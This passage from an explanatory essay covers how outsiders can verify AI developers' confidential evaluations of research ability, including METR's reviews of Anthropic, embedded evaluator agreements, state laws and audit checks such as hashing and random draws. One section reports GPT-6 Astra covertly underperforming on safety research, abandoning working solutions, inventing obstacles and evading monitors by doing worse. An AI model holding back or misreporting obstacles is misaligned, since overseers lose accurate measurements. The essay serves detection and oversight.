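The agents found a cause in about 35% of the investigations, but staff shipped the agent's fix unchanged in fewer than 1%. Either figure could be reported as the system's success rate. The lower one probably understates the agents' ability, since some alerts may have been false alarms, and engineers can reject a working fix because they prefer another. For incoming work, evaluators should report how many tasks reach each stage.

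### Combining a frozen set with a rolling set

A developer can test on both past and incoming work. It can use a frozen set of past tasks to compare models and a rolling set of new tickets to check whether scores on the frozen set still predict success on current work.

1. Freeze 200 past tasks, and run every new model on all of them under the same conditions.
2. Each quarter, draw 100 new tickets at random and save a snapshot of each. Staff often ask an agent for help without opening a ticket, so the draw should include those requests too.
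3. Run the newest model on the 100 snapshots while the staff do the work as usual. Then have engineers grade the results.
4. Run the previous model on the same snapshots.
5. Compare each model's scores on the frozen and rolling sets.

The results for three models might look like this:

| Model | Frozen set | Rolling set | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 50% | 42% | 8 |
| Summer | 60% | 51% | 9 |
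| Fall | 75% | 53% | 22 |

In spring and summer, models scored 8 or 9 points higher on the frozen set than on new work. Subtracting that gap from later scores would not have given the developer an accurate estimate in the fall. It would have predicted that the fall model would solve about 66% of the new tickets, but the model solved only 53%.

The 13-point shortfall suggests that the frozen set may have stopped working, but it could be due to chance, because the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 14 points with 100 tickets per quarter. With 300 tickets, the margin would be about 10 points, and the same shortfall would be unlikely to be due to chance.

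The fourth step helps find the cause. If the summer model solves about 51% of the fall tickets, as it did with the summer tickets, the new tickets probably aren't any harder. In that case, the fall model has most likely learned answers from the frozen set, or the developer has tuned it to that kind of task. The developer should replace the frozen set.

If the summer model solves only 38% of the fall tickets, the incoming work has become harder for agents. This could happen if staff automate their routine jobs and stop requesting them. The frozen set would still be useful for comparing models, but the developer would need a new correction before using the set to estimate how much current work an agent can do.

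The main expense is the time engineers spend grading. If they review three results for every ticket (two agents' and the staff's own) and each review takes an hour, grading 100 tickets a quarter takes 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of one person's time. Evaluators can reduce this by rejecting results that clearly don't run before engineers review the rest.

The finished tickets can become the next frozen set, as long as the developer keeps them and their fixes out of its training data. Evaluators won't have to reconstruct each task's environment, because they saved a snapshot of it on the day the work began.

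## How outsiders can check a confidential result

Suppose a developer announces that its newest model solved half of a random sample of its engineers' tickets. Nobody outside the company can look at those tickets, because they might reveal a training method that competitors lack, the size of a new computing cluster, or the planned date of the next model. Each snapshot contains a copy of the company's code. Publishing the tasks would also ruin them as a test, because the fixes would soon end up in training data.

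*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also defends secrecy on the grounds that some of the information behind Anthropic's safety work could help malicious actors. The public therefore gets a number, sometimes with a paragraph about the tasks in a system card, and has to decide whether to believe it.

To check the number, an outsider has to establish five things. A developer could get each of them wrong in either direction, by accident or on purpose.

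| What an outsider must establish | What would lower the score | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are real work | Adding contrived puzzles | Adding invented easy tickets |
| The selection was fair | Choosing only problems that stopped a project | Keeping only small changes with good tests |
| The developer properly tried the model | A basic harness or a short time limit | Prompts that give away the fix |
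| The grading was sound | Tests that reject valid solutions | Credit for partial answers |
| The developer reported every run | Reporting only the worst of several | Reporting only the best of several |

A developer can do many of these things without making a false statement. For example, it can give its model two hours for a job that took an engineer a week, disclose the time limit, and still get a score too low to be useful.

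Outsiders can't assume that a developer's errors all lean the same way, because developers have reasons to want scores that are too low or too high. A company can avoid the cost of extra precautions if its model scores just below the threshold in its safety framework. GPT-6 Astra's debugging score in September was below OpenAI's threshold, possibly by a single bug. But investors may pay more for a company whose AI does much of its research. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it might soon meet its own threshold, which readers could take as a warning or as an advertisement.

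### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's claims about AI research and development. These are broad claims about risk and speed, which are harder to check than a single score. But as with a confidential score, METR had to judge evidence that its readers can't see.

The first concerned Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, in which the company argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. In one section, it made that argument about the danger that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would automate research in any field. In May 2026, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

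Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had shown that people give badly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a survey of 20 people each answer is worth five percentage points. METR's other main objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

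METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a whole field. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. A reviewer with independent evidence can therefore judge whether a conclusion is right even when the argument for it is weak, which readers of the report alone could not do.

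METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal suites of AI research evaluations. METR had seen some of this evidence in other collaborations, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Even with the review, readers could not judge whether the internal evaluations were sound.

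In September, METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1 but has fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). METR based that assessment largely on information Anthropic supplied. An evaluator in that position can find contradictions and weak reasoning, as METR did in May, but can't find an undisclosed run.

### The November documents

METR's staff had much better access for the two documents it published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free model use, mostly for analyzing the data.

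*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't request or receive access to run those models itself. It could compare the records with each other and with what researchers told it, but it couldn't check whether a test would give the same score again.

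The first document concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's conclusion. METR published its benchmark analysis, in which scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Those figures alone are consistent with anything from almost no change in the rate of improvement to nearly a tripling. METR also relied on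 other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Full publication would have let other experts dispute METR's interpretation, though it would not have settled the question.

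Some of the most useful disclosures are about the process, including the outside evaluator's own incentives, which readers need to know. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

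The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had given METR a private version of the August report, and comparing it with the public version provides the best argument for this kind of access. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's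 central estimate but gave readers little sign of how close that estimate was to two.

In November 2026, the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White acknowledged that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

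### What the evaluators inside each company may see and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside OpenAI: METR; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; Apollo Research, which studies models that secretly work against their developers; and Goodfire, which specializes in examining what happens inside a model.

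Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe their terms in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risk assessments | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whether models subvert oversight |
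| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones but can't veto a report | OpenAI can request them for non-public information | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Other limits on publishing | – | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo Research confirms it independently |

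Anthropic's terms are broader, at least for METR. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI has not met its chief executive's September pledge to match Anthropic on employee-level access, but he still welcomes the pilots because they are voluntary.

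Two of the restrictions at OpenAI would be a serious problem for anyone checking an evaluation of research ability. The first is a ban on publishing results about internal models. A model can speed up research as soon as staff start using it, possibly months before the public hears of it, so the ban covers the period that matters most. The second is that an evaluator may need OpenAI's confirmation to repeat what an engineer tells them, such as that the company ran a test five times and reported one result.

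The agreements contain some protection. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

None of the four OpenAI pilots covers the company's AI research and development evaluations. Transluce and Apollo Research work on alignment. METR works on misbehavior during a large training run and on OpenAI's monitoring, and Goodfire works mainly on findings for OpenAI's own researchers. Under the announced plans, nobody outside OpenAI will examine the 41 research bugs or the threshold OpenAI compares them with.

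### What state laws require

These agreements are voluntary. Three American states have laws that require large developers to disclose some information about safety, and one of them also requires audits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe these duties:

| State | Law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
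| New York | RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Outsiders can learn a company's threshold from its published framework, but not whether the score the company compares with it is right. A badly chosen sample of tickets doesn't count as an incident, so incident reports won't reveal it. Whistleblower protection may help more, because probably only a few employees will know about a discarded run, and outsiders would need one of them to report it. No state law requires annual audits until 2028, when Illinois becomes the first state to do so. Even then, how much an audit reveals about a test of research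 ability will depend on whether the auditor examines the tasks themselves.

### Technical checks

A trustworthy result requires more than access. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders design their work to verify or refute specific claims by the developer. An auditor can test the claim that "The model solved 82 of 164 tasks, drawn at random from the tickets of five teams", but "Our agents can't yet replace a research engineer" is too vague.

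Six checks can help, and each catches a different way of cheating.

| Check | Cheat it catches | Cheat it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the task set | Swapping tasks or changing tests after seeing the scores | Choosing an unfair set beforehand |
| Random draw by the auditor | Picking convenient tasks from the list | Leaving jobs off the list |
| Reruns on the developer's machines | Inventing scores | Using tests that are wrong every time |
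| Sealed set held by a third party | Training or tuning the model on the test | Running the model with a poor harness |
| A few declassified tasks | Using prompts that reveal the fix, or unfair tests | Hiding the same faults in tasks that stay secret |
| Calibration on a public set | Running every test with a poor harness or too little time | Using a different setup for the secret tasks |

**Hashes.** A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file changes the string completely. With a sound function, nobody can in practice recover the file from the string or construct a second file that gives the same one. Before running any model, the developer publishes a string for each task:

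c = H(r ‖ t)

Here t is the task file, r is a long random string, ‖ joins them end to end, and H is the hash function. Without r, a competitor could guess the wording of a short ticket and confirm the guess by hashing it. After the evaluation, the developer shows the auditor r and t, and the auditor recalculates c. If the result matches the original, the task hasn't changed.

The file should contain the prompt, hidden tests, snapshot, time limit and planned number of runs, so that a developer can't change any of these after seeing the results. All the strings must also go into one public register, because a developer could otherwise commit to ten sets of tasks in ten obscure places and later mention only the one with the best score.

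**Random draws.** Once the developer has committed to its sampling frame (the list of eligible tasks), the auditor draws tasks from it. To show that nobody steered the draw, the two sides can agree to base it on a number that neither controls, such as the result of a later public lottery. Anyone with the list can then repeat the draw.

The developer may have left embarrassing jobs off the list, so the auditor should also pick jobs at random from an independent record, such as the log of who used which GPUs, and check that they are on the list. If 5% of all jobs are missing from the list, checking 60 will turn up at least one missing job about 95% of the time. This check can't catch jobs that leave no trace in the independent record.

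After the draw, the developer may say some tasks are too secret even for the auditor. This will sometimes be true, but the auditor should count these tasks and report the range of possible scores, as with tasks that evaluators couldn't prepare.

**Reruns.** The auditor chooses some of the tasks, runs the model on them at the developer's offices and compares the results with the reported ones. To check that this is the model originally tested, the auditor can compare a hash of its weights with one that the developer published at the time of that test.

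Rerunning an evaluation is a poor way to detect that a developer ran it many times and chose one result. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the developer runs the set ten times. On average, the lowest score will be about 42% and the highest about 58%. If the developer reports the highest, an auditor who repeats the set once will probably get a score near 50%, but the margin of error on the difference between two runs is about 14 points, so the 8-point gap wouldn't prove that the developer chose its best run. Counting the runs works better because each one uses GPUs and leaves records. An auditor who finds records of ten runs but only one reported score can ask the developer to explain the difference.

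**Sealed sets.** A third party can keep tasks that the developer's training teams never see. SWE-Bench Pro holds back 858 of its tasks this way. If the tasks came from confidential work, the third party would have to hold the developer's code, which few developers would allow. As a compromise, the developer could keep the tasks encrypted on its own machines and give an outside auditor the key.

A sealed task set doesn't stay secret for long, because the model has to read the tasks to attempt them. If the model runs on the developer's usual servers, the prompts and its answers end up in the company's logs. The auditor can have the logs deleted and confirm the deletion, or use each set only once. Neither precaution helps if the model already learned the fixes from the company's code, so the tasks should also be newer than the model's training data.

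Developers can publish some confidential tasks once they are no longer sensitive, so that anyone can check whether the prompts gave too much away or the tests were unfair. For example, a ticket about a training framework that the company has since abandoned may be safe to publish after a year. If the auditor chooses at random from the tasks that are safe to publish, a few are enough to expose a common fault. If 30% of a confidential set were broken, the share OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, five random tasks would include at least one broken task 83% of the time, and ten would 97% of the time.

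If the developer chooses which five tasks to publish, it can choose its best ones. Because the hash of each task is already public, outsiders can at least confirm that the published tasks were in the original set.

One check is calibration, in which the developer runs the same model, with the same harness and time limits, on its own tasks and on a public stand-in that outsiders can also run. If outsiders get 55% on the public tasks and the developer reports 40% on them, the developer's setup is probably too weak, and its confidential score is probably too low as well. The auditor has to confirm that the developer used the same settings for both sets. Contamination complicates the comparison, but less than usual, because both sides are testing the same model on the same tasks.

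### A model that doesn't try

A result could pass all six checks and still be too low, because the checks test the developer's honesty, not whether the model performed as well as it could. A model that holds back will do so on both real tasks and randomly drawn ones, and may do so again when the auditor reruns them.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that this had happened with GPT-6 Astra. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research without telling them. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

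The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. The company had already written in September that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes escaped detection by deliberately doing worse, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI stressed that this evidence came largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Still, an auditor can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show that it is holding back.

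None of this shows that Astra held back on the 41 research bugs. In OpenAI's experiment, the model did better when the work concerned capabilities, and most debugging probably looks like ordinary engineering. But six of the 41 tasks involve auditing models for unwanted behavior, which is safety research. Astra may have missed the threshold by one task, so holding back on one of these six could have changed the result.

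Evaluators can look for hidden underperformance in several ways:

1. Run the same tasks with different stated purposes, and treat the higher score as closer to the model's real ability.
2. Save every version of the code that the agent writes, and run the hidden tests on all of them. If an early version passed and the agent replaced it with one that fails, a person should find out why. Agents also do this by mistake.
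3. Compare the new model with its predecessor task by task, and read the logs wherever the old model usually succeeds and the new one usually fails.
4. Compare the score with the model's success at similar jobs in the staff's daily work.

The first method needs a lot of data. With 41 graded items under each description, the margin of error on the gap between 10% and 16% would be about 14 points. Reducing it to 6 points would take about 240 items under each description, and reliably detecting a 6-point gap would take about twice as many. The method also fails if a model holds back whenever it suspects a test, whatever the stated purpose. The fourth method can detect this if the model doesn't also hold back during real work.

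### Standard figures for every developer

Even a well-checked score from one company is hard to interpret if no other company reports the same thing. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measurements that all developers could track. Besides tests of research ability, these include how researchers spend their time, how many researchers there are, how the company divides its computing power, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert the people in charge of them.

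Some researchers argue that no single measurement is reliable, but that several together can compensate for each other's weaknesses. An outsider can therefore check a confidential score by comparing it with other measurements. If a developer reports that agents can do 20% of its engineers' tickets, but its time records show that the engineers have almost stopped writing code, at least one of the figures needs an explanation.

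Chan and colleagues also recommend that companies track whether AI is automating safety research as quickly as capabilities research. Tests of research ability are one of the easiest ways to do this, because evaluators can label each task as safety or capabilities research. OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra complicates this comparison. The results could suggest that safety research is harder to automate, even though part of the difference comes from the model's reluctance.

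Some of the figures would be too sensitive to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly releasing only totals for the whole industry. The figures reported this way could include how developers divide their computing power, which METR was going to check before Anthropic dropped that part of its assessment. Industry totals protect companies less when few companies report. If three developers report and the government publishes the average, each can use its own figure to work out the average of the other two.

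A standard form for a single evaluation would be easier to introduce, since most of what an outsider needs to know doesn't reveal anything about the tasks. A completed form might look like this:

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame | All 4,200 tickets that five teams opened from April to June |
| Drawn at random | 200, by an outside auditor |
| Turned into tasks | 164 |
| Left out | 21 needed too many GPUs, 11 lacked logs, 4 were too secret for the auditor |
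| Conditions | One attempt per task, eight hours, same harness as the staff use |
| Complete runs | Two started, two reported |
| Tasks solved | 82 in the first run (50%), 84 in the second (51%) |
| Possible range for all 200 | 41% to 60% |
| Auditor's reruns | 30 tasks, of which 3 had a different result |
| Requests the developer refused | One, for the chat logs of a confidential project |
| Newest training data | March 31 |

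Readers of this form would learn that the missing tasks alone could make the headline figure of 50% wrong by about ten points in either direction. The form would reveal almost nothing to competitors about how the company trains its models. The auditor, not the developer, should fill in the lines about the draw, the reruns and the refused requests.
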